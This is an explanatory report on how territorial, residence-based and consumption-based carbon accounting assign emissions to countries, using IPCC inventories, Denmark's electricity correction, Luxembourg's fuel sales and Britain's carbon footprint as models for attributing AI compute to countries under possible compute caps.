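# Territorial and consumption-based carbon accounting as models for attributing AI compute to countries

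## Why a country's share of emissions or compute depends on the counting rule

Carbon accounting means measuring greenhouse gas emissions and assigning them to a company, a product or a country. A country's total depends on the attribution rule, which determines which country each tonne is assigned to. Since the early 1990s governments have based their climate pledges on emissions within their own borders. Critics of that rule would instead assign emissions to the country whose people buy the goods, whose companies run the ships and aircraft, or whose wells supplied the fuel. Proposals to limit the computing power available for artificial intelligence face the same dispute, since AI chips, the company that owns them and the people who use them are often in different countries.

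A hypothetical data centre in country H holds 100,000 H100-equivalents, meaning its AI chips have the combined capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors. A company based in country O owns and runs it. An AI developer in country R rents 70% of its chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour), and users in H take the other 30%. A firm in country V designed the chips. If an agreement gave every country a limited allowance of computing power, it would need a rule for deciding whose allowance these chips count against.

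Each country has a different connection to the chips. H can send inspectors and cut off the electricity. O's company chooses its customers and can turn one away. The developer in R gets most of the chips' computation, and V's government can refuse an export licence for the next shipment. The arrangement is also realistic. In the Hindustan Times interview *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the think-tank researcher Ryan Fedasiuk cites a White House statement that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand.

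### What there is to count

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines compute as the processing resource that a computational task requires. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes two quantities that the word covers. The first is hardware capacity, the number of operations the available chips can perform each second, written FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). The second is the total number of operations that somebody has used, written FLOP. Capacity is a stock that can be counted at a single moment, while operations are a flow, so a figure for them means little unless it refers to a period of time or a particular job.

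Chips differ a good deal in speed, so counting them requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The unit is based on specification sheets, and actual performance can differ from them, so two data centres with the same number of H100-equivalents may not do the same amount of work.

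One H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second, according to Barnett's figures. The data centre in H could therefore perform about 10^20 operations a second, or some 3 × 10^27 in a year at full capacity, which no real data centre sustains. That year amounts to 876 million chip-hours, of which the developer in R buys about 613 million. Chip-hours are also a flow, and a convenient one because cloud companies already sell much of their compute by the chip-hour. But a fast chip performs more operations in an hour than a slow one, so comparing rental contracts for different chips still requires converting to H100-equivalents.

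With cloud rental, one company can own the stock of chips while another uses the flow of compute. The customer buys time on chips that stay in the provider's building and uses them remotely. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Counting compute by owner and by user can therefore give very different results. In Epoch AI's ownership data, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI is not among them, but it may have used the most compute at that date of the five AI developers that Epoch AI measured, with a median estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

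A compute cap is an agreed or imposed limit on the AI chips or the computation that a country or firm may have or use. Barnett sketches both kinds of cap, though for researchers and AI developers rather than whole countries. A hardware cap of 5,000 trillion operations a second would let an actor own and use five H100s. A cap on operations might allow 10^21 FLOP a month, which the data centre in H could perform in ten seconds. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also counts operations, but for each training run. An international authority would monitor any run above 10^22 FLOP, which would take the same data centre a hundred seconds.

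The two kinds of cap require different enforcement methods. To enforce a hardware cap, Barnett suggests a central registry of chips and some means of verifying each chip's location. A cap on operations requires a running count, kept either by a counter on the chip or by a public body that allocates cloud compute. A hardware cap based only on ownership would not cover a developer that rents all its chips, but a cap on operations would.

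### One steel beam, three accounts

Climate statisticians have three main attribution rules, and a steel beam is enough to tell them apart. Suppose that a mill in country A makes the beam and releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide in doing so. A shipping line from country C carries it across the ocean and releases another tenth of a tonne on the way. A builder in country B puts it into a block of flats. (The tonnages are invented, to keep the sums easy.)

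Territorial accounting counts emissions in the country where they are released. A is assigned the mill's two tonnes and B is assigned nothing. The ship's tenth of a tonne goes into no country's total because, as the OECD (2024) explains, the national inventories that governments file under the UN climate convention leave international transport out of their totals. According to the European Environment Agency's *European Union CO2 emissions* (2013), the territorial method was the only one that international environmental law accepted as an account of a country's emissions and of its efforts to cut them.

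Residence-based production accounting counts the emissions of a country's resident firms and households wherever they occur. A still has its two tonnes, and C now has the ship's tenth of a tonne. The European Environment Agency describes a resident company as one that has had its economic interest in a country's territory for more than a year, so the mill would remain a resident of A, and its emissions would stay in A's account, even if foreign investors bought it. The OECD gives the example of an airline based in country B that flies domestic routes in country A. The territorial rule counts the emissions from those flights in A's account, and the residence rule counts them in B's.

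Consumption-based accounting counts emissions in the country whose residents finally use the goods or services. The builder is in B, so all 2.1 tonnes are assigned to B, although nobody burned any fuel there. These are the beam's embodied emissions, meaning everything released along its supply chain. Statisticians trace them with input-output models, which are large tables of trade between industries. Heinonen notes in *Consumption-Based Accounting* that some consumption accounts assign consumption to the place where it happens and others to the consumer's home country, so a tourist's hotel and meals may be counted in either country.

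| Rule | A (mill) | B (builder) | C (shipping line) | No country | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Residence-based | 2.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Consumption-based | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |

The last column stays the same under any consistent rule, meaning one that counts each tonne exactly once, provided the accounts include a line for tonnes that no country claims. For traded goods, if a country emits P in production, of which X goes into its exports, and M is the emissions embodied in its imports, its consumption-based total is P − X + M. One country's exports are another's imports, so the X and M terms cancel when all countries are added together, leaving only the sum of P.

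Countries' shares can change a lot with the counting rule, though. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) puts the United Kingdom's greenhouse gas emissions for 2022 at 405 million tonnes on the territorial measure, 500 million on the residence measure and 740 million on the consumption measure. Apart from differences in scope, most of the extra tonnes in the consumption figure already appear in other countries' territorial accounts. According to a 2024 policy brief for T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks that advises the G20, the G20's advanced economies imported 1,550 million tonnes more carbon dioxide through trade in 2021 than they exported, while its emerging economies exported 2,020 million tonnes more than they imported. The remaining 470 million tonnes must have gone to countries outside the G20. The G20's share of world emissions is 84% on the production count and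 82% on the consumption count, so most of the movement is between its members.

"Territorial" and "production-based" name two different definitions, but the T20 brief notes that the literature commonly uses them as synonyms. The brief itself describes production-based accounting as a count of emissions within a specific territory. The OECD applies "production-based" to both territorial inventories and residence accounts, while ONS and the European Environment Agency use "production" only for the residence measure. The two rules give the same result for a steel mill but can differ for ships, aircraft and other vehicles that cross borders. According to the OECD, emissions from Danish-owned ships abroad account for most of the gap between Denmark's two figures. Britain's residence figure for 2022 is nearly a quarter higher than its territorial one. Readers should therefore check whether a figure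 for a country's "production-based emissions" includes its ships and aircraft abroad.

### Four questions to put to a counting rule

Every rule gives the same world total, so arithmetic cannot determine which is best. The rules differ in how well they work once governments, companies and imperfect data are involved. Four questions cover most of these differences: who can measure the quantity, who has legal power over it, what the count misses, and who objects to the rule.

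Emissions get harder to measure as accounting moves from territory to production to consumption. According to the European Environment Agency, statisticians build production accounts from territorial ones and consumption accounts from production ones, so errors in the territorial accounts carry through to the other two. In 2013 they also had no standard method for the consumption step, and different methods gave different results. The T20 brief argues that better trade data have since removed this obstacle, at least for the G20, but Heinonen still lists imprecise estimates among the barriers to using consumption accounts in policy.

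Compute should be easier to count than emissions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that chips are physical goods that people can identify, count and track. In practice, the difficulty depends on whether one wants to know who owns the chips, where they are or who uses them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but that the facilities it had identified housed only 15% of them. Epoch AI was looking for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government with inspectors should be able to locate a much larger share. Use is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders do not know how Google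 divides its chips between its own laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. Company records would narrow the range, but CSET found no generally accepted standard for compute accounting comparable to those for money or carbon.

A government may be able to measure something without having authority over it. International law recognises several grounds for a state to claim jurisdiction, and *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi et al., 2026) discusses two that matter for data centres. The territorial principle covers conduct inside a state's borders or with substantial effects there, and the nationality principle covers a state's own citizens and companies wherever they act. The host state, the operator's state and the users' state may all have claims on one data centre. Whether a claim gives a state control depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation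 and existing agreements. Of the 775 data centre projects outside the United States in the paper's dataset, American companies operated 18% by number and 48% by investment value. The paper describes this breakdown as rough, because no operator could be identified for projects worth 36% of the total. Consumption-based carbon accounts have a simpler version of the same problem, because B can tax the beam at its own border but has no say over what the mill in A burns.

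Emissions and chips can go uncounted because the rule leaves them out, like the ship's tenth of a tonne, or because nobody has found them. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a named company, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to a mixture of smaller known firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Activity can also move outside the area being counted. Economists speak of carbon leakage when a regulation inside an area causes emissions to rise outside it, as when a mill shuts in a country with a carbon tax and its customers order from a country without one. ONS notes that leakage does not affect the consumption measure, which assigns the beam's emissions to the country where it is used, wherever the mill is.

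Objections to a counting rule tend to come from the countries to which it assigns more emissions. According to the T20 brief, production-based targets put a disproportionate burden on emerging economies, where much of the carbon-intensive industry is, and make rich importers look more successful than they are. A consumption rule would shift that burden to the importers, and Heinonen observes that governments are reluctant to adopt policies that curb their own people's consumption. For compute, the sensitive issue is sovereignty. Richardson and colleagues cite India's data centre policy and the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, both of which present domestic data centres as a way to protect national or European control. A government that has paid for a data centre will not like a rule that credits it to a foreign operator. It may also object if the rule counts the data centre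 against its own allowance while foreign customers rent most of the chips.

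## National greenhouse gas inventories: counting where the emission happens

Industrialised countries that belong to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) file a national inventory every year, all using the territorial rule. The inventory is a set of tables estimating how much of each greenhouse gas came from energy use, industrial processes, farming and land use, and waste. Statisticians calculate most of these figures from records of human activity rather than from direct measurements at a chimney. Their method comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science.

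Under the IPCC's guidelines, national inventories should include emissions and removals "within national territory and offshore areas over which the country has jurisdiction" (Sanz Sánchez, Bhattacharya and Mareckova, 2006, *Reporting Guidance and Tables*). A removal is carbon dioxide taken out of the air, for instance by a growing forest. Under this rule, emissions from an oil platform in the Danish part of the North Sea count in Denmark's inventory, whoever owns the platform and wherever the oil goes.

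Countries can still disagree about what their territory includes. Denmark's first report to the convention, in 1994, left out Greenland and the Faroe Islands, which are part of the Danish kingdom. The UN's reviewers suggested that the obligations of both governments might need clarifying. Greenland later had its own reduction target of 8%, while Denmark's was 21%.

### From coal to carbon dioxide

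Most entries in an inventory are the product of two numbers. The activity data measure how much of an activity took place, such as the amount of coal burned or the number of cows kept. The emission factor is the amount of gas released per unit of that activity.

Suppose a country's power stations burn a million tonnes of steam coal in a year. Statisticians first convert the weight into energy. The default value in IPCC (2006) for this class of coal is 25.8 terajoules per thousand tonnes, so a million tonnes contain 25,800 terajoules. The IPCC's default emission factor is 94.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule, so burning the coal releases about 2.44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

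The same arithmetic works for cattle. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Denmark's Third National Communication on Climate Change* forecast that the country would have 524,000 dairy cows in 2010, each producing 117 kilograms of methane a year. Multiplying the two gives about 61,000 tonnes of methane, an estimate that doesn't require measuring each cow's emissions.

Countries that have not tested their own fuel use default values, which can be inaccurate. The IPCC gives a 95% range of 19.9 to 30.5 terajoules for the energy content of a thousand tonnes of steam coal. With the emission factor held fixed, the million tonnes in the example could have released between 1.9 and 2.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A government can narrow that range considerably by sampling its coal, but it still needs records of the weight of coal burned.

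Those records already existed for fuel, because governments had long collected energy statistics for their own purposes. The International Energy Agency (IEA) and the UN gathered these statistics from national administrations by questionnaire. By 2006 the IEA's statistics covered about 130 countries, which together consumed about 98% of the world's energy. The data for other parts of an inventory were much weaker. In its 1994 report, Denmark estimated that its forests and land had absorbed 2.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, but left the figure out of its national total because the statistics behind it were so poor.

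### Electricity that crosses a border

Electricity is an awkward case for the territorial rule, because a power station can burn coal in one country to light houses in another. UNFCCC (1996), a note by the convention's secretariat for its scientific advisers, describes the problem. In 1993 the countries of Western Europe exchanged 136.9 terawatt-hours of electricity, or 7% of what they generated. France was by far the largest exporter, selling mostly surplus nuclear power.

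The carbon dioxide emitted to generate traded electricity depends on which country exports it. Norway generated more than 99% of its electricity from hydropower, while Denmark generated about 97% in thermal plants, many of them coal-fired. Norway and Sweden tended to export in wet years, when their reservoirs were full, and import in cold or dry ones, so the same cable could carry almost carbon-free power one year and coal power the next.

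In principle, either the exporter or the importer could do the accounting. But the secretariat found no "obvious basis" on which the importer could calculate the emissions alone, because it would need to know which power stations had supplied the electricity, or at least the exporter's average mix, and only the exporter had that information. The secretariat therefore compared two arrangements that did not rely on the importer alone.

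Under the generator option, each country counts the emissions from its own power stations, including those that run for export. The secretariat saw practical advantages because every industrialised country already collected data on fuel consumption, the IPCC had published a method for converting the data into emissions, and countries would not have to negotiate with their neighbours. The drawback was that a country would not be responsible for emissions from the electricity it imported, while an exporter burning fossil fuel would find its own target harder to meet.

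Under the bilateral agreement option, the importer adds the emissions to its inventory and the exporter subtracts the same amount, using data the two countries share. The consuming country then has the main responsibility, which the secretariat counted as an advantage. It also thought the arrangement would let countries that wanted a joint target pursue it openly through electricity trade. A study of Denmark, Norway and Sweden had found that a common target and electricity trade could both make reductions significantly cheaper than if each country acted alone.

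The bilateral option needed much more administration, however. Countries would have to exchange data and agree on every adjustment, and there was no accepted method for estimating emissions from another country's power stations. The secretariat said a method would have to specify whether to calculate emissions for each trade, each month or each year, who takes responsibility for electricity lost in transmission, and what happens when power passes through more than two countries.

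It is difficult to determine which power stations supplied an electricity export. Suppose an exporter generates 80% of its electricity from nuclear plants and 20% from coal, and the coal plants release 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Its average is then 0.18 tonnes per megawatt-hour. If it sells 10 terawatt-hours and both countries use the average, 1.8 million tonnes move to the importer's account. But if the nuclear plants were running anyway and the exporter burned extra coal to meet the order, the sale caused 9 million tonnes of emissions. The secretariat noted that averages could understate emissions in this way, though the two countries' combined total would stay correct as long as both used the same figure.

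National inventories still use the IPCC's territorial boundary, which has the same effect as the generator option. California later made a different choice for its own emissions cap. The territorial rule uses convenient data and also has a legal argument in its favour, because a government can tax, license or close a power station on its own soil. Denmark had a law limiting carbon dioxide from its electricity sector, but could not have passed one for Poland's. The legal argument is weaker for consumption, because an importing government also has some power there. It can tax electricity use or subsidise insulation, but if the electricity is imported, the resulting emissions saving appears in the exporter's inventory.

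### Denmark's request for a correction

While the secretariat was writing its note, Denmark was already correcting its emissions figure for 1990, the year against which governments measured their targets. Denmark had imported a lot of electricity from Norway and Sweden that year, so its coal plants had burned less coal than usual. Danish officials estimated that emissions would have been 6.3 million tonnes higher if Danish plants had generated that electricity, and they added this amount to the figure.

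UNFCCC's *Report on the in-depth review of the national communication of Denmark* (1996) examined how Denmark corrected its 1990 carbon dioxide emissions for imported electricity. Denmark had assumed that average Danish coal-fired plants would have generated all the imported electricity, and the correction came to about 11% of its gross emissions. The correction was understandable because electricity trade could swing by as much as 30% of Danish consumption depending on rainfall in Norway and Sweden, and the government did not want to redesign its climate policy in response to these swings.

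The reviewers recorded a serious objection that a country may count tonnes nobody released if it adds emissions for imported electricity, and that tonnes its power stations did release may appear in no account if it subtracts emissions for exports. They said Denmark was aware of this problem. Denmark had at least published both corrected and uncorrected figures.

The disagreement mattered more once emission limits became binding. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries, the EU divided its joint target among its members, and Denmark's share was a 21% cut by 2008–2012. Denmark attached a declaration about the unusual base year, but in March 2002 it had to accept a legally binding decision based on the uncorrected figure. The Council of Ministers and the Commission gave a political assurance that they would take Denmark's assumptions into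 account when they fixed the final amounts in 2006.

Denmark asked for the equivalent of 5 million tonnes a year, or 25 million over the five years. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 14 December 2006 determining the respective emission levels* (2006) settled the dispute by giving Denmark 5 million extra units in total, a fifth of what it had asked for. Each unit allowed one tonne.

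| | Base year (Mt) | Allowed per year (Mt) | Allowed 2008–2012 (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 69.5 | 54.9 | 274.5 |
| Corrected for 1990 imports | 75.8 | 59.9 | 299.5 |
| Final, with extra units | 69.3 | 55.8 | 278.8 |

The figures are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The first two rows use Danish estimates from 2003, and the final base year is implied by the Commission's allocation. After the members revised their base-year data, the EU's joint allowance was 11.4 million tonnes larger than the sum of their individual allowances. The Commission took Denmark's extra units from part of this difference, so they did not come out of another member's allowance. It described the transfer as recognition of Denmark's "special situation" and did not change the territorial rule.

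The correction would not have solved Denmark's larger problem, the emissions from exported electricity. In 2003 the Danish Environmental Protection Agency expected the country to emit 80.1 million tonnes a year in 2008–2012, including 9.9 million from generating electricity for export, all of which would count against Denmark. A consistent correction for trade would have raised base-year emissions and also removed the 9.9 million tonnes, but the countries buying the electricity would have had to accept those tonnes.

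### Fuel counted where drivers buy it

The main exception to the territorial rule for road vehicles is that inventories count their carbon dioxide in the country where the fuel was sold, even if the driver burns it elsewhere. This exception also exists for the sake of the data. *Introduction to National GHG Inventories* (Goodwin, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019) explains that fuel sales statistics are widely available and usually much more accurate than records of where vehicles drive. A GHG Management Institute training lesson repeats the expectation in the IPCC's 1996 guidelines that the resulting error in national totals would be small.

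For most countries that is probably right. Luxembourg is the standard exception because it is small, has many cross-border commuters, and has had cheaper fuel than its neighbours. According to the IEA's *Luxembourg 2026* (2026), transport accounts for 53% of its greenhouse gas emissions, driven by energy use by non-residents living near the border. The OECD puts transport's share above 60%. A commuter who fills up in Luxembourg and drives home to France adds the emissions from the whole tank to Luxembourg's inventory.

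Counting emissions where the fuel is sold at least assigns them to a government that can influence them, since Luxembourg sets its own fuel taxes. The OECD recommends bringing Luxembourg's fuel prices closer to those of neighbouring countries, partly to discourage "fuel tourism". But a driver who responds by filling up in France only moves the emissions to the French inventory. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg's Greenhouse Gas Emissions Drop by 3.5% in 2025* reports provisional figures for 2025 that put transport emissions 48% below their 2005 level. Working out how much of that drop reduced total emissions would require knowing how much fuel the same drivers bought across the border.

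The guidelines treat several other activities similarly. Fuel for deep-sea fishing counts in the country that supplied it. If carbon dioxide stored underground leaks across a border, it counts in the country where the operator injected it. Carbon dioxide from burning wood does not count in the energy total, because the land-use tables already record the carbon when the forest loses it. Goodwin and colleagues explain that this is done to avoid double counting.

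A country's inventory includes the fuel its armed forces burn in vehicles, aircraft and barracks. However, Sanz Sánchez and colleagues instruct countries to leave emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter out of the national total and list them separately as a memo item, as they do for fuel used in international flights and shipping. The guidelines ask governments to document which operations they have included, but readers may not learn much from the result. Denmark's 2003 tables show 97,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from military vehicles in 2001 and zero for multilateral operations in every year. The zeros could mean that there were no such emissions or that nobody recorded them separately.

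The guidelines have codes for this problem, such as "NE" for emissions that occur but that nobody has estimated and "NO" for activities that do not occur in the country. Denmark had not used them in its first tables either, and the UN reviewers complained that they could not tell negligible emissions from missing ones.

### How far to trust the totals

Governments compile their own inventories, and outside experts then review them. The team that reviewed Denmark's first report had members from China, Hungary, Italy, the OECD and the UNFCCC secretariat. It spent five days in Copenhagen in August 1995, where Danish officials explained the method behind the electricity correction, which the written report had not made clear. Inventories have since become more standardised. Those of industrialised countries must now cover every year from the base year to two years before the filing date, so a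 new method normally means recalculating the old figures too.

Reviewers do much of their checking by comparison. They can divide a country's reported emissions by its activity data to get an implied emission factor, then compare it with other countries' factors. In the coal example, the factor is 2.44 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal. A country reporting 1.5 would need to explain the difference, though it might just burn poorer coal. For Luxembourg's 2025 inventory, the UNFCCC secretariat compared the factors for important sources with the range reported by other developed countries, and identified sources that had become important since the previous submission. The reporting rules let a country omit a source as insignificant only if its emissions are below 0.05% of the national total or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower, which for Luxembourg means a few thousand tonnes.

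These checks are good at finding arithmetic errors, unusual emission factors and missing sources. They are much less useful for finding errors in national fuel statistics, because the reviewers start from the same statistics. Denmark's base-year emissions total stayed between 69.3 and 69.7 million tonnes through several revisions in the 2000s, which suggests its records were consistent. However, the total would be just as stable if the same wrong coal figure had been used each time.

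China is the best-known case of conflicting official statistics. Guan and colleagues (2012), in *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, calculated the country's emissions once from national energy statistics and once by adding up provincial statistics. The provincial total for 2010 was 1.4 billion tonnes higher, a difference about as large as Japan's annual emissions. A territorial rule provides no way to choose between the two totals.

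### Reporting under the Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement extended regular reporting well beyond the industrialised countries. Its members must file a transparency report every two years, though the least developed countries and small island states may file at their discretion. Each report contains a national inventory and the information needed to track progress towards the country's climate pledge. The first reports were due by the end of 2024 and the second are due by the end of 2026. Industrialised countries also continue to submit annual inventories under the convention. *Luxembourg's 1st Biennial Transparency Report* (2025), from the country's Ministry of the Environment, Climate and Biodiversity, contains the inventory followed by a chapter on progress towards the national target.

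The United States filed its first transparency report in December 2024, a month before Donald Trump returned to office. It then missed the April 2025 deadline for its annual inventory. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and Trump ordered a withdrawal from the UNFCCC the same month. Leaving the UNFCCC takes a year from formal notice, so the United States is legally required to file an annual inventory until at least January 2027.

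## Britain's carbon footprint: counting where the goods are consumed

Britain publishes an account under each of the three main attribution rules every year, so its statistics show how much the results can differ for a single country. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) compiles the territorial inventory and ONS the residence account. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) publishes the consumption account, which it calls the UK's carbon footprint. According to Defra's *UK and England's carbon footprint to 2023*, the footprint includes households' direct emissions from driving and heating their homes, as well as the emissions embodied in what they buy.

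| Measure | 2023 (Mt) | Change since 1990 | Newest figure (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | 384 | −51% | 367 (2025, provisional) |
| Residence-based | 480 | −43% | 478 (2024) |
| Consumption-based | 699 | −24% | 699 (2023) |

The figures are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The territorial row uses DESNZ's *2024 UK Greenhouse Gas Emissions, Final Figures* (2026) and the UK government's *2025 UK greenhouse gas emissions* (2026). The residence total comes from ONS's *UK Environmental Accounts* (2026), where 2024 is 0.4% below 2023. The footprint comes from a model that the University of Leeds runs for Defra. Owen's *Consumption-based accounts for the UK, 1990 to 2023* (2026) describes how the model works. Owen gives the territorial fall as 53%, which matches DESNZ's figure for 2024 rather than 2023.

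According to ONS (2026), Britain's footprint has fallen by 222 million tonnes since 1990, so it must have been about 921 million tonnes that year. That was roughly 130 million tonnes above the territorial total, and by 2023 the gap had widened to 315 million. Some of the widening comes from differences in scope, such as the treatment of international flights, but most of it comes from trade. The Leeds model takes its data on British industry from the residence account, and the difference between the residence and consumption totals grew from about 80 million tonnes to about 220 million, which is three-quarters of the widening.

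Territorial emissions fell fairly steadily, while the footprint rose to a peak of 984 million tonnes in 2007. The footprint follows spending, so it falls quickly in a recession. It dropped 17% by 2009 because of the financial crisis, and 14% in 2020 because of the pandemic. It then rose 15% by 2022, and Owen attributes most of the increase to household spending on transport, restaurants and hotels.

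Britain cut its territorial emissions more by changing how it generates electricity than by moving factories abroad. Coal provided 65% of the fuel for power stations in 1990 and none in 2025, according to the UK government. But industrial emissions also fell by 74% over the period, and blast furnace closures were the main reason for a further 12% drop in 2025. The footprint would reflect less of that drop if British builders replaced the furnaces' steel with imports.

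The UK government's *Carbon footprint for the UK and England to 2022* (2025) divides the previous edition's total for 2022 into imports (404 million tonnes), goods and services produced in Britain (211 million) and households' own fuel (125 million). Between 1996 and 2022, emissions from British products consumed in the UK fell by 48%, or about 195 million tonnes, but emissions from imports rose by 56%, or about 145 million tonnes, which cancelled three-quarters of that saving. Imports from China accounted for 85 million tonnes in 2022, four times as much as in 1996, and imports from the EU for 67 million.

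### From purchases to emissions

A car sold in Leeds contains steel, and the mill that made the steel bought ore and electricity from other companies. Counting only the car factory's emissions would miss most of this chain. Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, includes the rest of the chain by using a table of purchases between industries. When the table covers several countries and the trade between them, economists call it a multi-regional input-output (MRIO) model.

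A world with two countries, A and B, each with one industry, is enough to show the method. All quantities are in units of money, as in real input-output tables.

| Seller | Bought by A's industry | Bought by B's industry | Bought by A's residents | Bought by B's residents | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's industry | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| B's industry | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

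The first two columns of numbers form the transaction matrix, usually written Z, which contains purchases by industries that will use the goods to make something else. The next two columns are final demand, the purchases by people who finally use the goods. In real accounts final demand also includes government spending and investment, so a new hospital counts in the country that builds it.

The next step is to divide each industry's purchases by its own output. A's industry buys 20 units from B to make 100 units, so the coefficient is 0.2. All four coefficients in this example are 0.2. They form the coefficient matrix, which economists write as A (unrelated to country A). It shows the inputs needed to make one unit of each industry's output.

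Total output x has to cover both the industries' own needs, Ax, and final demand, y. So x = Ax + y, and solving for x gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹y

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. The term (I − A)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse. It states how much each industry has to produce, counting every stage of the supply chain, for one unit to reach a final buyer. Here it has the value 1.33 for the industry that sells the product and 0.33 for the industry in the other country.

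The inverse is a shortcut for adding up an endless series of orders. If A's residents buy 60 units from their own industry, that industry orders 12 units from itself and 12 from B to make them. Those 24 units require 4.8 more from each country, then 1.92 from each, and so on. The orders shrink by 60% at every stage, and the total comes to 80 units of output in A and 20 in B. Multiplying 60 by the inverse's entries, 1.33 for A and 0.33 for B, gives the same totals.

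To calculate emissions, each industry's output is multiplied by its emission intensity, the tonnes it releases per unit of output. A's industry releases 0.5 tonnes and B's releases 2. Over the whole supply chain, one unit of A's product causes 1.33 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 2 = 1.33 tonnes, and one unit of B's causes 0.33 × 0.5 + 1.33 × 2 = 2.83 tonnes. Defra publishes figures of this kind for Britain as "spend-based emissions multipliers".

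The last step is to multiply the emissions per unit by what each country's residents bought. A's residents bought 60 units from A and 30 from B, which comes to 80 + 85 = 165 tonnes. B's residents bought 30 units from B, which comes to 85 tonnes.

| Emitted in | For A's residents | For B's residents | Territorial total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| B | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Consumption-based total | 165 | 85 | 250 |

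The table's rows give the territorial accounts, and its columns give the consumption accounts. Both add up to 250 tonnes. A's total is more than three times as large under the consumption rule as under the territorial rule. Of the 120 tonnes released in B for A's residents, 80 come from products they bought from B, and 40 come from components that B's industry supplied for products made in A. A count limited to finished imports would miss those 40 tonnes.

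Owen mentions that researchers sometimes use a simpler method, which adjusts a country's emissions for all its trade without following components to the final buyer. In the example, B releases 125 tonnes at home to produce its exports of 20 units of components and 30 units of finished goods. A releases 12.5 tonnes to produce its exports of 20 units of components. A's adjusted total is then 50 − 12.5 + 125 = 162.5 tonnes, and B's is 87.5. These totals differ slightly from 165 and 85 because some components cross the border twice. The simpler method subtracts from A's total all 12.5 tonnes behind the components it exports, although 7.5 of those tonnes come back in goods that A's residents buy. It also adds to A's total 5 tonnes behind components from B that end up in goods for B's residents. Together the two errors make A's total 2.5 tonnes too low.

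### Building the British table

The Leeds model does the same calculation on a much larger scale. It divides the world into 11 regions, including Britain, China, the United States and the EU, and each region's economy into 112 sectors. That gives a table of purchases with about 1.5 million cells.

The British data come from the ONS's national accounts, which show how much each industry bought and, for some years, how much of that came from abroad. The accounts do not show which foreign industries supplied the imports, so Owen takes those proportions from international databases. She uses EXIOBASE, built by a group of universities and research organisations, for the years before 2010, and FIGARO, from the EU's statistical office Eurostat, for 2010 onwards.

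Neither database uses the same categories as ONS. FIGARO, for example, has 64 industries, so the model splits some of them to reach 112. It splits them in proportion to Britain's own output, which assumes, as Owen acknowledges, that a Brazilian industry has the same mix of products as its British equivalent. ONS's tables separating domestic from imported supplies cover only 11 of the 34 years from 1990 to 2023. The model fills most of the gaps by interpolating between the tables on either side. The last table is for 2019, so the model applies the 2019 shares to 2020 through 2023, a period that includes the pandemic and the first years of Britain's new trading relationship with the EU.

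A balancing procedure then adjusts the cells repeatedly until every row and column adds up. This makes the table consistent but doesn't show whether the original data were right.

Using money instead of physical quantities also introduces errors. The model assigns the same emissions to every pound spent on one sector's products from one region. If one shirt costs twice as much as another from the same sector and region, the model assigns it twice the emissions, even if the factories used the same cloth and electricity. Errors like this partly cancel when statisticians add up a whole country's spending, but they matter much more when someone uses the multipliers to compare individual products.

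The headline fall of 24% since 1990 starts from one of the least reliable estimates in the series. Owen rates the estimates for 2010 and 2013 to 2015 as the most accurate and those for 1990 and 1991 as the least accurate, because they rely on tables from other years. For this reason, Defra's previous release measured most of its changes from 1996.

### How much carbon crosses borders in goods

*Growth in Emission Transfers via International Trade from 1990 to 2008* (2011) contains the first global estimates, over a long period, of emissions from making traded goods and services. Peters and colleagues built a database of 113 countries and 57 sectors. These emissions rose from 4.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990 to 7.8 billion in 2008, or from 20% to 26% of the world total.

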